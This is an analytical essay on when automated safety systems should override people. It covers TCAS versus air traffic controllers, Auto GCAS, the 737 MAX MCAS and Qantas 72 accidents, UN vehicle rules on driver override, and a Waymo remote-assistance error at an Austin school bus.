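All 71 people died. The Tupolev's crew noticed and discussed the contradiction. Three seconds after the advisory, a copilot with no official duties on the flight pointed out that it was a command to climb. The instructor, who was in command, answered that the controller was guiding them down. The copilot asked, "descend?" The pilot flying then pulled back on the controls, and the descent stopped getting steeper. One second later, the controller repeated the order to descend, and the pilot soon pushed the nose down again.

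The controller also told the crew that the other aircraft was at their two o'clock, ahead and to the right. It was on their left, as their cockpit display showed. The crew therefore had evidence that the controller had misunderstood the situation, but less than half a minute to realize it.

The BFU named two immediate causes: the controller noticed the conflict too late, and the Tupolev's crew followed his order instead of their advisory. The order that prevailed came from the person who had initially overlooked the danger. The BFU also criticised the air navigation company, which had for years tolerated one controller working alone at night while a colleague rested.

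In both accidents, the controller's order began seven or eight seconds before the resolution advisory. A rule giving the advisory priority would therefore be of little use unless it also required pilots to reverse a manoeuvre they had just begun.

Law describes a case in which a crew followed the collision-avoidance system instead of a controller. An Airbus A319 had climbed through 10,000 feet by mistake, and its pilot was already descending on a controller's order when the system advised a climb, so the pilot climbed. A nearby Airbus A340 had permission to climb but followed its advisory to descend, and the two aircraft passed 1,020 feet apart.

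### What the rules said, and what they say now

Sources disagree about how clear the international rules were before these accidents. BFU called them incomplete and partly contradictory. According to FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*, the rules' ambiguity led national regulators and equipment manufacturers to interpret them differently. But ICAO's letter of August 2002, sent two months after the collision, presents the matter as already covered by its documents. It quotes 1997 training objectives under which pilots given contradictory instructions should follow the advisory, and guidance that pilots must avoid manoeuvring against one.

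The letter helps to explain the disagreement. The clearest instruction was in training material attached to an earlier letter. The rules of the air, which pilots were more likely to know, left the captain responsible for whatever action would "best avert a collision", including manoeuvres based on an advisory. ICAO also noted that "a number of States" had told crews to follow advisories immediately, which implies that others had not. Law adds that at the 747's airline, manoeuvres based on seeing the other aircraft took precedence over advisories. A captain could therefore follow the company's manual and still break the 1997 guidance.

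The Japanese investigators wanted the system's orders to take precedence over those of controllers (Fullbrook, 2002). Their commission recommended a clearer rule, but its final report is dated 12 July 2002, eleven days after the collision in Germany.

ICAO then amended its procedures. Pilots must now follow a resolution advisory even when it conflicts with a controller's instruction, unless doing so would clearly endanger the aircraft. They must not manoeuvre in the direction opposite to the advisory, even if they believe they can see the other aircraft. The Swiss aviation office, FOCA, repeated the duty to follow advisories in *Resolution advisories* (2025).

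One reason for the rule is the age of the controller's data. Law explains that a controller's radar typically updated every 4 to 10 seconds and showed altitude in steps of 100 feet. The altitude shown for a climbing or descending aircraft could lag by up to 500 feet. TCAS updates every second, and with newer transponders it receives altitude in steps of 25 feet. An aircraft descending at 2,500 feet per minute loses more than 400 feet in 10 seconds, so a controller who reads the display correctly may still choose the wrong direction.

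The controller also may not know which advisories the systems have given the pilots. At Überlingen, the Boeing's crew reported their advisory 23 seconds after receiving it and 13 seconds before the collision. Over Yaizu, the DC-10's crew reported theirs ten seconds after the aircraft passed each other. Once a pilot reports an advisory, the controller must stop giving that aircraft instructions that would change its path.

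Even a prompt report may not be enough. In another of Law's cases, the crew of an ATR 72 immediately reported their advisory to descend, but the controller then repeated an order for the oncoming Boeing 737 to descend. The 737's pilot obeyed the controller, so the ATR had to descend much further than planned and came into conflict with a third aircraft below.

The best argument for giving the controller the last word is that the controller sees all the traffic in an area and may know of an aircraft that the system cannot detect. In that case, however, the ATR met the third aircraft because the 737's crew had disobeyed its advisory. Law estimates that if both crews had followed their advisories, each aircraft would have moved only 300 feet.

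The strongest reason for the rule is coordination, and it holds even if a controller's judgement is sometimes better. Each system's plan is based on the other aircraft either obeying its own advisory or carrying on much as before. A pilot who works out a better manoeuvre cannot tell the other crew about it in time.

### Do pilots obey?

Radar recordings show that pilots often do not fly TCAS advisories as required. *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022) assessed 1,176 initial advisories that lasted at least 8 seconds, taken from a year of data covering over nine million flight hours in the busiest part of European airspace. Pilots correctly followed no more than 33% of instructions to climb or descend, whichever method the researchers used and whether they measured after 8, 12 or 16 seconds.

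The measurement is harder than it sounds. A pilot in level flight who reacts in 5 seconds and accelerates normally reaches 1,500 feet per minute after 8.1 seconds, and so would fall slightly short at the 8-second check. The researchers' second method allowed for this by calculating the vertical speed that a pilot could have reached:

speed at the advisory + (3 × 483) − 300

in feet per minute. Three seconds are left after the reaction time, 483 is the normal change per second, and 300 is a tolerance for inaccurate radar data. An aircraft descending at 1,500 feet per minute when the system says "climb" passes the 8-second check if it has slowed its descent to about 350. Even with this allowance, correct responses to climb and descend advisories remained at or below a third.

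Other figures from Eurocontrol's work differ widely. Drozdowski and Michalski's *What's going on up there?* reported that pilots followed 38% of all advisories and ignored or flew against 58%. *TCAS Needs Your Help!*, from the international controllers' federation IFATCA, gave 34% as the share flown in the opposite direction. FlightGlobal reported opposite reactions to up to 22% of climb and descend advisories, whereas the second method puts them at around 5%. Much of the gap probably comes from aircraft that were already moving the wrong way and had begun to change course.

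The 33% makes the situation look worse than it is. By the second method, about 40% of responses to climb and descend advisories were in the right direction but too weak, and a weak response can still prevent a collision. Law describes a Boeing 737 at its maximum altitude that managed to climb only 100 feet, which still added to the separation created by the other aircraft's descent. In a similar case, another 737 pilot decided climbing was impossible and descended towards an aircraft that was correctly descending too.

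Fortune (2015) reported an earlier Eurocontrol study in which about 25% of pilots failed to take the correct evasive action. The figure was 36% when the system issued a follow-up alarm. The study's sample of more than 800 flights included no accidents. Michalski and Drozdowski also found that pilots responded incorrectly to more than half of the advisories that strengthened or reversed an earlier one, but did not investigate why. Airline crews generally did better than cargo, business and military crews, but the country of registration made no significant difference.

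Some aircraft cannot take part in the coordination. In a two-week sample of airline flights, 0.6% had the system in a mode that gives only traffic advisories and 1.4% had it switched off, out of service or not installed.

Aviation has therefore settled who should prevail, but a person still has to fly the manoeuvre, so the advisory may not be carried out. One response is to automate that step. Airbus' *Safe Handling of TCAS Alerts* promotes a function that connects TCAS to the autopilot, which can then fly the advisory.

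The system has also changed to account for crews that do not follow its advisories. Over Yaizu, both aircraft were descending together, and the version they carried could not reverse its advisories in that situation. It told the 747 to climb, and then to climb faster. Version 7.1, now mandatory in Europe, detects when two aircraft are still converging vertically despite an advisory and can swap the directions it gave them. At Yaizu, the 747 could then have continued down while the DC-10 climbed. But a reversal only works if the crews have time to respond, and the crew that followed the first advisory has to undo what it has just done.

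### Automatic recovery in fighter aircraft

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), fitted to several types of US fighter, takes control of the aircraft. Unlike TCAS, it is designed to prevent pilots from flying undamaged aircraft into the ground after losing consciousness, orientation or awareness of altitude. Such crashes accounted for 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, according to *Auto GCAS*, a page from Lockheed Martin, which developed the system with the US Air Force and NASA.

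The software continuously predicts the path the aircraft would follow in a recovery and compares it with a digital map of the terrain. When that path leaves almost no clearance above the ground, the system rolls the wings level, pulls up at 5g (five times the normal force of gravity), and returns control once the aircraft is clear. The pilot can override or assist the system at any point. In one case, a student pilot in an F-16 lost consciousness in a hard turn, the system began the recovery, and the student woke up and pulled harder.

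The system is designed to act late so that it stays out of the pilot's way. Air Combat Command, which is responsible for the US Air Force's fighters, says the system must activate only when a ground collision would otherwise occur. Fighter pilots fly low and steeply on purpose. If the system intervened several seconds earlier, it would interrupt manoeuvres they had under control, and they might switch it off.

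An F-22 dive shows how much height a recovery needs. As EurAsian Times reports, the system took over 4,520 feet above the sea with the aircraft flying at 800 mph (358 m/s) and its nose 42 degrees down. A 5g pull leaves roughly 4g to bend the flight path, because gravity uses up the rest. The height lost is then

v² ÷ 4g × (1 − cos 42°) = 358² ÷ 39.2 × 0.257 = 840 m

or about 2,750 feet. The F-22 came within 1,730 feet of the water, so it actually lost 2,790. It had considerable height to spare, which suggests that the F-22's version of the system acts earlier than the F-16's.

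Lockheed Martin credits the system with saving 12 F-16s and 13 pilots since late 2014, the highest published count for that aircraft. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 11 aircraft and 12 pilots. For the F-22, Lockheed Martin counts one save and the Air Force Safety Center counts three. Deciding whether a pilot would have recovered unaided requires judgement, so small differences are unsurprising. None of these counts measures how often the system acted needlessly.

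The US armed forces are still extending their use of the automatic ground collision avoidance system. Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet* reports that every active F-22 had the system, as did nearly all of the Air Force's F-35As and about two-thirds of its F-16s. Air Education and Training Command's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026) describes how the Air Force was expanding and upgrading it on F-16s in spring 2026. The US Navy plans to install it on two more types of aircraft, according to Aviation Week.

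### The 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX's engines are larger and mounted further forward than those on earlier 737s, and they tend to push the nose up when it is already high. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to counteract this. MCAS read the angle of attack, the angle at which air meets the wing. If the angle was too high while the pilots were flying manually with the flaps retracted, MCAS moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down.

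The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one of them on any flight. A pilot could stop MCAS with the trim switches on the control wheel, which move the same part of the tail, but it could start again five seconds after the pilot released them. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

On 29 October 2018, the sensor feeding MCAS on Lion Air flight 610 read about 21 degrees too high. Indonesian investigators found that the captain countered MCAS's nose-down movements more than 20 times before handing control to the first officer, whose corrections were too small. The aircraft dived into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people aboard.

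Another crew had flown the same aircraft with the same fault the previous evening. They switched off the electric motor that moves the tail and landed safely. Crews could therefore override MCAS, but they first had to work out what was wrong while alarms sounded and the controls shook. Pulling back on the control column, which stops other automatic nose-down trim on the 737, did not stop MCAS.

After that accident, Boeing and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) told pilots to use the cut-out switches. On 10 March 2019, the crew of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 did so after a sensor gave an impossible reading of about 75 degrees. But the aircraft was flying so fast that they could not turn the manual trim wheel against the force of the air on the tail. The electric trim came back on, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and all 157 people aboard died. The NTSB agreed with the Ethiopian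 investigators that MCAS was a cause, but argued that they had paid too little attention to the crew's actions, including how fast the crew flew.

Regulators grounded the aircraft worldwide. When the FAA allowed it to fly again in November 2020, Boeing had changed MCAS to compare both sensors and stop operating if they disagreed by more than 5.5 degrees. The new version acts only once each time the angle becomes too high, and it can move the tail only as far as the pilots can counteract with the control column alone. The FAA also required simulator training. The European regulator also wanted a third source for the angle, which Boeing agreed to develop.

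### Qantas flight 72

Comparing several sensors does not help if the comparison itself is flawed. On 7 October 2008, Qantas flight 72, an Airbus A330 with 315 people aboard, was cruising at 37,000 feet off Western Australia. One of the three units supplying air data to its flight control computers began to produce brief, false spikes, including very high angles of attack.

To filter out such spikes, the computers held the last good value for 1.2 seconds when one value differed too much from the others. But if a second spike was present just as that period ended, the false value could get through. The software then responded to a stall that was not happening by pushing the nose down.

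The captain pulled back on the sidestick, at first with no apparent effect. The aircraft lost 650 feet before recovering, then dived again less than three minutes later and lost another 400 feet. People not wearing seat belts hit the ceiling. Australian investigators found that at least 110 passengers and nine crew members were injured, 12 of them seriously. The crew landed at Learmonth, a remote airfield.

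Airbus first gave crews a procedure for switching off a faulty unit, then redesigned the filtering so that such spikes could no longer cause a dive. Investigators never established why the unit produced the spikes, so the fix had to work whatever their cause. That is a reasonable aim for a system that may fail in ways its designers did not foresee.

### When automatic priority is safe

The four systems differ in several respects that help to explain their records:

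| System | Source of data | Trigger | Duration | Override |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCAS | Transponder replies every second | A predicted near miss, up to 35 seconds ahead | Until the aircraft are clear | The pilot normally flies the manoeuvre |
| Auto GCAS | Navigation data and a terrain map | An imminent ground collision | One recovery | Available throughout |
| Original MCAS | One sensor | A high angle reading | Repeated without limit | Trim switches, then a cut-out |
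| A330 in 2008 | Three units, compared by a flawed method | An apparent stall | Seconds, twice | Sidestick, after a delay |

Independent sensors are the most obvious safeguard, but TCAS is only partly independent of the controller's radar. Both get altitudes from the same transponders, so a wrong altitude can mislead both. TCAS's main advantages over the controller are fresher data and a coordinated plan. The 737 MAX already had a second sensor, and simply comparing the two would have revealed the fault in both crashes. The Qantas dives show that designers also have to test how the software behaves when its sensors disagree.

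A narrow trigger limits how often bad data can cause an intervention. Auto GCAS intervenes only when the position, flight path and terrain map together indicate an impact within seconds. MCAS needed only one high angle-of-attack reading while the pilots were flying manually with the flaps up, conditions that occur on nearly every flight. It did not check whether the reading was plausible, so it could act on a reading of 75 degrees, an angle no airliner reaches in a normal climb.

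People have a chance to recover from a wrong automated intervention if it is brief. The A330 had plenty of height, and its two dives ended within seconds. MCAS kept activating at low altitude, and each correction left the crew less time to diagnose the fault. Limiting how long an intervention lasts therefore does little good if the system can immediately repeat it on the same evidence.

The override has to work through the movement people make by instinct. Pilots whose aircraft dives pull back on the controls, but on the original 737 MAX this was not enough. The crew that landed safely the evening before the Lion Air crash did so with a less obvious override, but two other crews did not manage it.

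The consequences of a false intervention matter as much as any of these conditions. If Auto GCAS acts on wrong data, it usually pulls the aircraft up, away from the ground, whereas MCAS pushed the nose down. As with the stopping threshold for cars, a system needs less evidence to intervene when a mistaken intervention would do less harm.

The strongest reason to obey TCAS is that it coordinates the manoeuvres of both aircraft. Road vehicles lack this coordination, since a pedestrian receives no matching instruction when a car brakes or swerves. The argument that onboard systems have fresher data applies much better to road vehicles, because a remote assistant, like the controller at Zurich, works from a delayed picture and may not know what the vehicle has already begun to do. But most of the pilots in these cases could feel the aircraft move and correct it within seconds. An assistant a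 thousand kilometres away cannot override the car that way, so a driverless car needs more reliable protection against its own false alarms than an aircraft with an alert crew.

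## How far may a car resist the driver in its seat?

A driver in the seat feels the vehicle brake or swerve and can correct it at once. Vehicle rules rely on this and let the driver cancel automatic emergency braking (AEB) by pressing the accelerator hard, even when the system is right to brake. Newer rules let the car resist some inputs, mainly when the automation is driving or when the driver has probably hit the wrong pedal.

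Most of these rules come from the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations (WP.29), part of the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE). Countries that apply a UN regulation recognise each other's approvals under it. The United States writes its own standards.

### Cancelling the emergency brake

*UN Regulation No. 152* (2020) covers automatic emergency braking in cars and vans. When the system detects an imminent collision, it must command braking of at least 5 m/s². The driver must be able to interrupt both the warning and the braking, and any "positive action" that shows awareness of the emergency can count as an interruption. The regulation's examples include steering, operating the indicator, and kick-down (pushing the accelerator to the floor). Each manufacturer gives the testing body a list of the actions its cars accept.

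UNECE's *Regulation No 131* (2014) gives drivers of lorries and buses the same power over emergency braking. The braking may not begin until the time to collision has fallen to 3 seconds. At 80 km/h, a lorry is then 67 m from a stationary car. It needs 62 m to stop if it brakes at 4 m/s², the lowest rate that counts as emergency braking under the regulation.

Both regulations caution against false warnings and false braking so common that drivers are tempted to switch the system off. In Regulation 131's test for this, the vehicle drives at 50 km/h between two parked cars 4.5 m apart, and the system must neither warn nor brake. A driver who can cancel a false alarm with one foot has less reason to disable the system. When Teslas slowed for no visible reason, their drivers mostly did that.

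A second argument for the override is that Regulation 152 in effect lets the system wait until about a second before impact to brake. On a dry road, a car approaching a stationary car at 40 km/h must stop in time, but at 60 km/h it may still hit the other car at 35 km/h. At a steady 5 m/s², slowing from 60 to 35 km/h takes about 18 m, so the braking has to start when the time to collision is 1.1 seconds. A full stop from 40 km/h at the same deceleration also has to start at 1.1 seconds.

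By then a driver may still be able to steer around the obstacle. Moving a car 2 m sideways at 5 m/s² takes

√(2 × 2 ÷ 5) = 0.9 seconds

at any speed, whereas the time needed for a full stop rises with speed. At 60 km/h, a driver who wants to stop at 5 m/s² must start braking 1.7 seconds before impact, but one who wants to swerve can wait until 0.9 seconds before it. A system that always braked at 1.7 seconds would interrupt many drivers who were about to change lanes. And a car that ignored the steering wheel once it had begun to brake could block the only manoeuvre that still avoids the collision.

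The argument for letting the driver override the car is weaker for the accelerator. Pressing it helps if the alarm is false or the driver needs speed to get clear of something else. If the alarm is real, pressing it turns a harmless stop into a crash. In the Benavides case, a Tesla driver was pressing the accelerator while Autopilot steered, and a Florida jury in 2025 still put part of the blame on Tesla.

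Regulation 152 lets a driver override a single AEB intervention at any speed, but it is stricter about switching the system off. If a car has an off switch, turning AEB off must take at least two deliberate actions and must be impossible above 10 km/h, and the system must come back on the next time the car starts.

The US rule for cars and light trucks, Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard (FMVSS) 127, sets a stricter braking requirement. As NHTSA issued it in 2024, with a deadline of September 2029, the car must avoid a stationary vehicle ahead from up to 50 mph (80 km/h) without help from the driver. From that top speed, even a car braking hard at 8 m/s² must start 1.4 seconds before it would hit the other vehicle, half a second before the last moment to swerve. A system that has to prevent more collisions by braking alone will more often act while an alert driver could still avoid the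 collision another way, which increases that driver's need for a working override.

### When the car is doing the driving

The override makes sense in an ordinary car because the driver has been watching the road all along. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) follows the same reasoning for Level 2 assistance. The driver remains responsible, and the system must assist without limiting the driver's ability to intervene at any time.

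At Level 3, the driver no longer has to watch the road. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers automated lane keeping, in which the system steers, accelerates and brakes at up to 130 km/h on roads that have a central barrier and no pedestrians or cyclists. The driver may be watching a film on the car's display until the system signals them to take over. If they suddenly turn the wheel, they could be reacting to a real danger, or they could have had only half a second to look at the road.

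The regulation deals with each control separately:

| Driver's action | Effect while the system is driving | Clause |
|---|---|---|
| Turns the wheel | Overrides the steering, if the turn is firm and long enough | 6.3.1 |
| Brakes harder than the system, or holds the car at a standstill | Overrides the system's speed control | 6.3.2 |
| Presses the accelerator | May override the speed control, within limits | 6.3.3 |
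| Makes any of these inputs and so creates an imminent collision risk | The system may weaken or ignore the input | 6.3.6 |
| Switches the system off | Takes effect, but the system may delay it during an emergency manoeuvre | 6.2.4, 6.2.5.3 |

Under the regulation, braking harder than the system "shall" override it, while pressing the accelerator only "may", and even then the car must still meet the regulation's safety requirements. One of these is a minimum distance to the vehicle in front, so a driver cannot use the accelerator to tailgate while the system is driving. The difference fits the risks, because needless braking usually does less harm than needless acceleration.

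The force and duration required at the steering wheel vary with the driver's attentiveness. The car treats the driver as attentive if they are looking at the road or the mirrors, or have turned their head towards the driving task. Designers can therefore require a firmer turn from someone looking at a phone. In terms of the worked example above, the car estimates how reliable this operator is at this moment instead of using an average.

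The rules also prevent a gap in which nobody is steering. If a driver brakes hard with both hands off the wheel, the car slows, but the system keeps steering and immediately prompts the driver to take over. It then switches off if the driver takes hold of the wheel in response and the car confirms that they are attentive. It also switches off if the driver brakes or accelerates while holding the wheel, steers firmly enough to override it, or uses the off switch, which must also ensure that the driver has control of the steering. If the driver never responds, the system brings the car to a stop, starting no sooner than 10 seconds after the prompt unless there is a serious failure.

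### What counts as an imminent collision

Clause 6.3.6 gives the car its greatest power over the driver. It applies to every control, including the brake, so a car could soften a driver's emergency stop if a lorry were close behind. But the car may intervene only when the driver's own input creates an imminent risk of collision. Under Regulation 157, a risk is imminent when braking at less than 5 m/s² can no longer prevent the collision.

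Three situations on a motorway show what the clause does. In each, the driver steers left.

The clause works best when the driver has not noticed a car alongside in the left lane. The system detects that car and may keep the driver's car in its lane.

In the second situation, the sensors have missed a dark piece of tyre on the road, and the left lane is empty. Steering left creates no collision risk, so the driver's firm turn overrides the system and the car avoids the debris.

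Now suppose both the debris and the car alongside are there. The system has not detected the debris, so it compares the driver's turn with a lane that appears clear, and may keep the car on course. Hitting the debris could still be the better outcome, since a piece of tyre is usually less dangerous than a sideswipe at 120 km/h. If the undetected object were a stationary lorry, staying on course would be much worse. Under the clause, the system accounts only for the collision its sensors can detect, and the driver has no quick way to report the other.

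Delayed switching-off can last longer than it sounds. The system may begin an emergency manoeuvre once a collision is imminent. For a stationary obstacle, that point lies at a distance of

v² ÷ (2 × 5)

which is 28 m at 60 km/h and 130 m at 130 km/h. The time to collision is then 1.7 and 3.6 seconds. If the obstacle is real, the delay prevents a startled driver from switching off the braking that is saving them. If it is a false alarm, the driver may have to sit through hard braking in fast traffic until the system no longer detects a risk.

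Under clause 6.2.6, once the driver has switched the system off, the car may not switch itself to another function that keeps steering or controlling the speed, which could leave the driver believing that the automation is still on. Automatic emergency braking and the other emergency systems must stay active.

A determined driver can usually still override the car. Taking the wheel and pressing the accelerator switches off lane keeping, and if automatic emergency braking (AEB) then activates, pressing the accelerator to the floor (kick-down) cancels it. Each step takes time and a separate action, so a driver is unlikely to complete them all by accident. During an emergency manoeuvre, however, the car can stop the driver at the first step.

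### When the driver presses the wrong pedal

A weakness of the kick-down rule is that it takes a fully pressed accelerator as proof that the driver understands the emergency. A driver who has mistaken the accelerator for the brake also presses it to the floor, and the natural reaction when the car speeds up instead of stopping is to press harder.

In this case, the sensor readings conflict with the driver's mistaken command but not with the driver's intention, which is to stop. Warning the driver about the wall ahead is not much use, since they can already see it.

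Japan, with its many elderly drivers, has pushed hardest for a technical remedy. In April 2019, an 87-year-old man sped through a crossing in Tokyo's Ikebukuro district and killed a woman and her three-year-old daughter. He blamed the car, but a court found that he had mistaken the accelerator for the brake.

The European Commission (2024) put a proposed UN regulation on "acceleration control for pedal error" to EU governments ahead of a vote at WP.29. Japan is making such systems compulsory on new models of cars with automatic transmissions from September 2028. In the test, the car stands 1 m or 1.5 m from an obstacle and the accelerator is fully pressed. The car must either avoid hitting the obstacle or hit it at no more than 8 km/h and at least 30% slower than it would without the system.

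The short distances explain why the car cannot leave the correction to the driver. Assume that it accelerates at 3 m/s². From 1 m away, it reaches the wall in

√(2 × 1 ÷ 3) = 0.8 seconds

at 8.8 km/h, and from 1.5 m in 1 second at 10.8 km/h. Hardly anyone notices the wrong pedal and moves their foot in that time. With a 30% reduction, the impact speeds would be about 6 and 7.6 km/h, so for this car the percentage is the stricter requirement. If nothing stood in the way and the driver needed 3 seconds to realise the mistake, the car would be doing 32 km/h by then, perhaps across a pavement.

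A test from standstill suits car parks and shop fronts, but it does not cover a case like Ikebukuro, where the car was already moving along a city street. At higher speeds, a hard press on the accelerator is much more often deliberate, for example when joining a motorway or overtaking, and cutting the power could itself cause a crash.

Whether pressing the accelerator hard is likely to be a mistake depends on the situation. A driver who floors it with a wall 1 m ahead almost certainly doesn't mean to, while one who presses it on an open motorway after the car has braked for a shadow almost certainly does. Rules that let the driver override AEB with the accelerator are therefore compatible with a pedal-error rule that makes the car ignore it, provided that each applies where its assumption about drivers holds. The hard cases lie in between, such as a car rolling through a car park at 15 km/h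 towards a pedestrian. At that speed, Regulation 152 requires AEB to react to cars but not to pedestrians, and a kick-down can cancel its braking.

Wrongly ignoring the driver also usually does little harm at a standstill, because the car stays where it is and the driver loses only a few seconds. However, a driver trapped between the barriers of a level crossing should drive through the barrier ahead, which to a sensor may be an obstacle like any other. Such a driver needs a way to override the car that a panicking driver would not use by accident. Pressing the pedal harder or longer is a poor signal because people who have confused the pedals do both. Releasing the pedal and pressing it again is a better signal because it takes a deliberate second action, much like the two actions that Regulation 152 requires for switching off AEB. However, a confused driver may also pump the pedal.

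A group is also drafting a global technical regulation on the same subject, which countries that don't apply UN regulations, such as the United States, could adopt. The group will hold its seventh meeting in Tokyo in February 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rulemaking.

### Can the driver "always" override?

All this resistance has to fit with the 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, which says that "every driver shall at all times be able to control his vehicle". GlobalAutoRegs' *1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic* (2013) records that this sentence had raised doubts about whether the convention allowed driver assistance, and that OICA, the carmakers' international association, had proposed new wording to set limits for automated systems.

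An amendment in force since 2016 settled most of the doubts by offering two ways to comply. A system that influences how a vehicle drives is acceptable if it meets the international rules on vehicle construction, such as the UN regulations, or if the driver can override it or switch it off. A car approved under Regulation 157 can comply the first way, so the convention does not forbid it from suppressing the driver's input.

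Article 34bis, a later addition, covers cars that have no driver. According to a United Nations explanatory note, it works by "deeming" the requirement for a driver to be satisfied while an automated driving system (ADS) drives under certain conditions. Without a human driver, the override principle has nobody to protect, at least under that treaty.

Section 1a(2) no. 3 of Germany's Road Traffic Act (StVG) requires that the driver be able to manually override or deactivate an automated driving function at any time. The same section also requires the function to comply with the international rules that describe it, so a lane-keeping car in Germany must satisfy both the Act and those rules.

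The requirement is easier to meet because the driver need only be able to override the system or switch it off "at any time". When the car suppresses a turn of the wheel under clause 6.3.6 of Regulation 157, the driver can still switch the system off. But if the car also delays switching off during an emergency manoeuvre, the driver can neither override the system nor switch it off for a second or more, so the requirement is not literally met. A manufacturer could avoid this problem because Regulation 157 permits a car to suppress an input or delay switching off but does not require it to do either.

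Regulation 157 has a similar inconsistency. Its introduction states that there is "always the possibility for the driver to override the system", but clause 6.3.6 limits this. In May 2026, the United Kingdom proposed replacing "override" with "deactivate" in the introduction, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026). That would be more accurate, though clause 6.2.5.3 would still be an exception. The Council of the European Union listed Regulations 131, 152 and 157 among the many that WP.29 might modify in June 2026.

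One defence of suppressing the driver's input is that it only filters out mistakes. The principle exists to protect the driver's decisions, and someone who hits the wrong pedal, or steers into a car they have not noticed, has not decided to crash. On this view, the car does what the driver wanted by ignoring the input. The argument is convincing for pedal errors at a standstill, where there is hardly any other explanation for the input.

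It is less convincing for clause 6.3.6, which allows the system to resist when it detects an imminent collision risk caused by the driver's input, whether or not that input was a mistake. Usually it is a mistake, but a driver may choose to scrape the central barrier to avoid a person who has climbed out of a broken-down car. The system may resist that too if it classes hitting the barrier as the collision. The attentiveness check affects how firmly the driver must turn the wheel, but clause 6.3.6 applies whether or not the check finds the driver attentive.

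Suppression is therefore a narrow exception to the principle. It is justified only if the sensors are right more often than the driver in these seconds. That is plausible for a driver who has just looked up from a screen, and for measurements such as the distance to a car in the next lane, but much less plausible for a driver who has been watching the road for the past minute. A better clause would let the car resist an inattentive driver more than an attentive one, using a check that the regulation already requires.

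### The new rules for automated driving systems

UN Regulation 185 covers more than lane keeping. WP.29 approved it in June 2026 together with a parallel global technical regulation, and UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) calls both the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems. Regulation 185 is not yet in force and can take effect at the end of January 2027 at the earliest. The United Nations (2026) notified the member countries of the text on 30 July, and it will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object within six months.

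The regulation covers cars, vans, lorries, buses and two classes of light vehicle. It relies less on fixed tests than Regulation 157 does. In March, the drafting group's Japanese co-chair told WP.29 that it depends more on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case and monitoring in service than on pass or fail criteria, as GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) reports. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is safe enough. The draft used a competent and careful driver as its standard, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a law firm's account from May.

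That account describes a bigger change to user inputs, giving disabling the manual controls while the ADS is active as an example of a safeguard against misuse. Under Regulation 157, the pedals and wheel work unless there is a reason for the system to resist. Disabled controls do nothing until the system has handed over. This would prevent a drunk passenger who grabs the wheel, or a child in the front seat who presses a pedal, from affecting the car. It would also prevent an attentive adult from intervening after seeing a chain across the driveway that the sensors have not detected.

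The drafters argued about this point. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2025) lists, among the documents related to the draft, papers that members of the group put forward in 2025 on the "suppression of controls" and on the state of the vehicle's controls. In May 2026, a month before the vote, the group listed "ADS deactivation" among the existing provisions that need amending or improving, and remote assistance among the subjects the first version does not cover, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Because so much depends on the safety case, two manufacturers could give different answers about when a driver may take over, and both could win approval.

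The test of a user's attention also leaves room for interpretation. The draft refers to a gaze at the area relevant to the driving task. Proposed guidance divides this area into zones, including the windscreen, side windows, mirrors and instrument display, and allows that a look at just one of them may be enough, depending on the system and the situation. Someone who has looked only at the instruments knows the car's speed but not what is in front of it. If the car accepted a sudden turn of the wheel because of such a look, it would be following a command from someone with little information.

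The question will not arise in some vehicles because they will have no pedals. Just Auto reports that NHTSA has proposed dropping the requirement for hand and foot brake controls in vehicles built to operate only with an automated driving system, and that vehicles with manual controls would stay under the present braking rules. A passenger in a vehicle without pedals could still request a stop if the maker provides a button, but could not brake harder than the system does.

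The successor to the drafting group will first meet in The Hague from 7 to 11 December 2026, with user safety on its agenda, according to GlobalAutoRegs. If the group takes up deactivation there, it will have to decide how quickly a car must return disabled controls to a person who asks for them. Regulation 157 allows a delay while a collision is imminent. A car that first has to check its user's gaze, reactivate the pedals and confirm a grip on the wheel could take longer than that, even on an empty road.

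## What has gone wrong when remote staff directed driverless cars?

When nobody sits in the driver's seat, any human command comes from a remote worker looking at a screen. Public records describe two ways this has gone wrong. In the Austin school bus case, a remote assistant gave a Waymo car a false answer, and the automated driving system acted on it. In several Tesla crashes, a remote operator took the controls and drove the car into something.

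### The school bus in Austin

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus heading west on East Oltorf Street stopped in the right lane to pick up children. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out, so Texas law required drivers to stop. An empty Waymo car coming the other way in clear daylight was the first vehicle to stop, according to the NTSB.

Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo sent its remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth car went by on the Waymo's right, and an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and so did the car behind it. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, and none hit anybody.

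The Waymo had behaved correctly until it received the answer from remote staff. The NTSB has not said what the car's software had detected. The question suggests that the software had tentatively identified a school bus, but it doesn't show whether the software had detected the lights or the stop arms.

The NTSB has also not explained the agent's answer. The question combined two: whether the vehicle was a school bus, and whether its signals were active. An agent who thought the answer to either was no would answer "No". The first three cars drove between the bus and the Waymo, and may have briefly hidden the stop arms from its cameras. The agent may also have taken four drivers going past as a sign that the bus was not loading. Investigators could test these guesses against the recorded video.

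Neither a missing US driving licence nor an outdated picture is likely to explain what went wrong, though the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey wondered about both. The Waymo staff who need only a foreign licence work overseas, and this agent was in Michigan. The connection delay for Waymo's US centres is far too short to matter when both the car and the bus are stationary.

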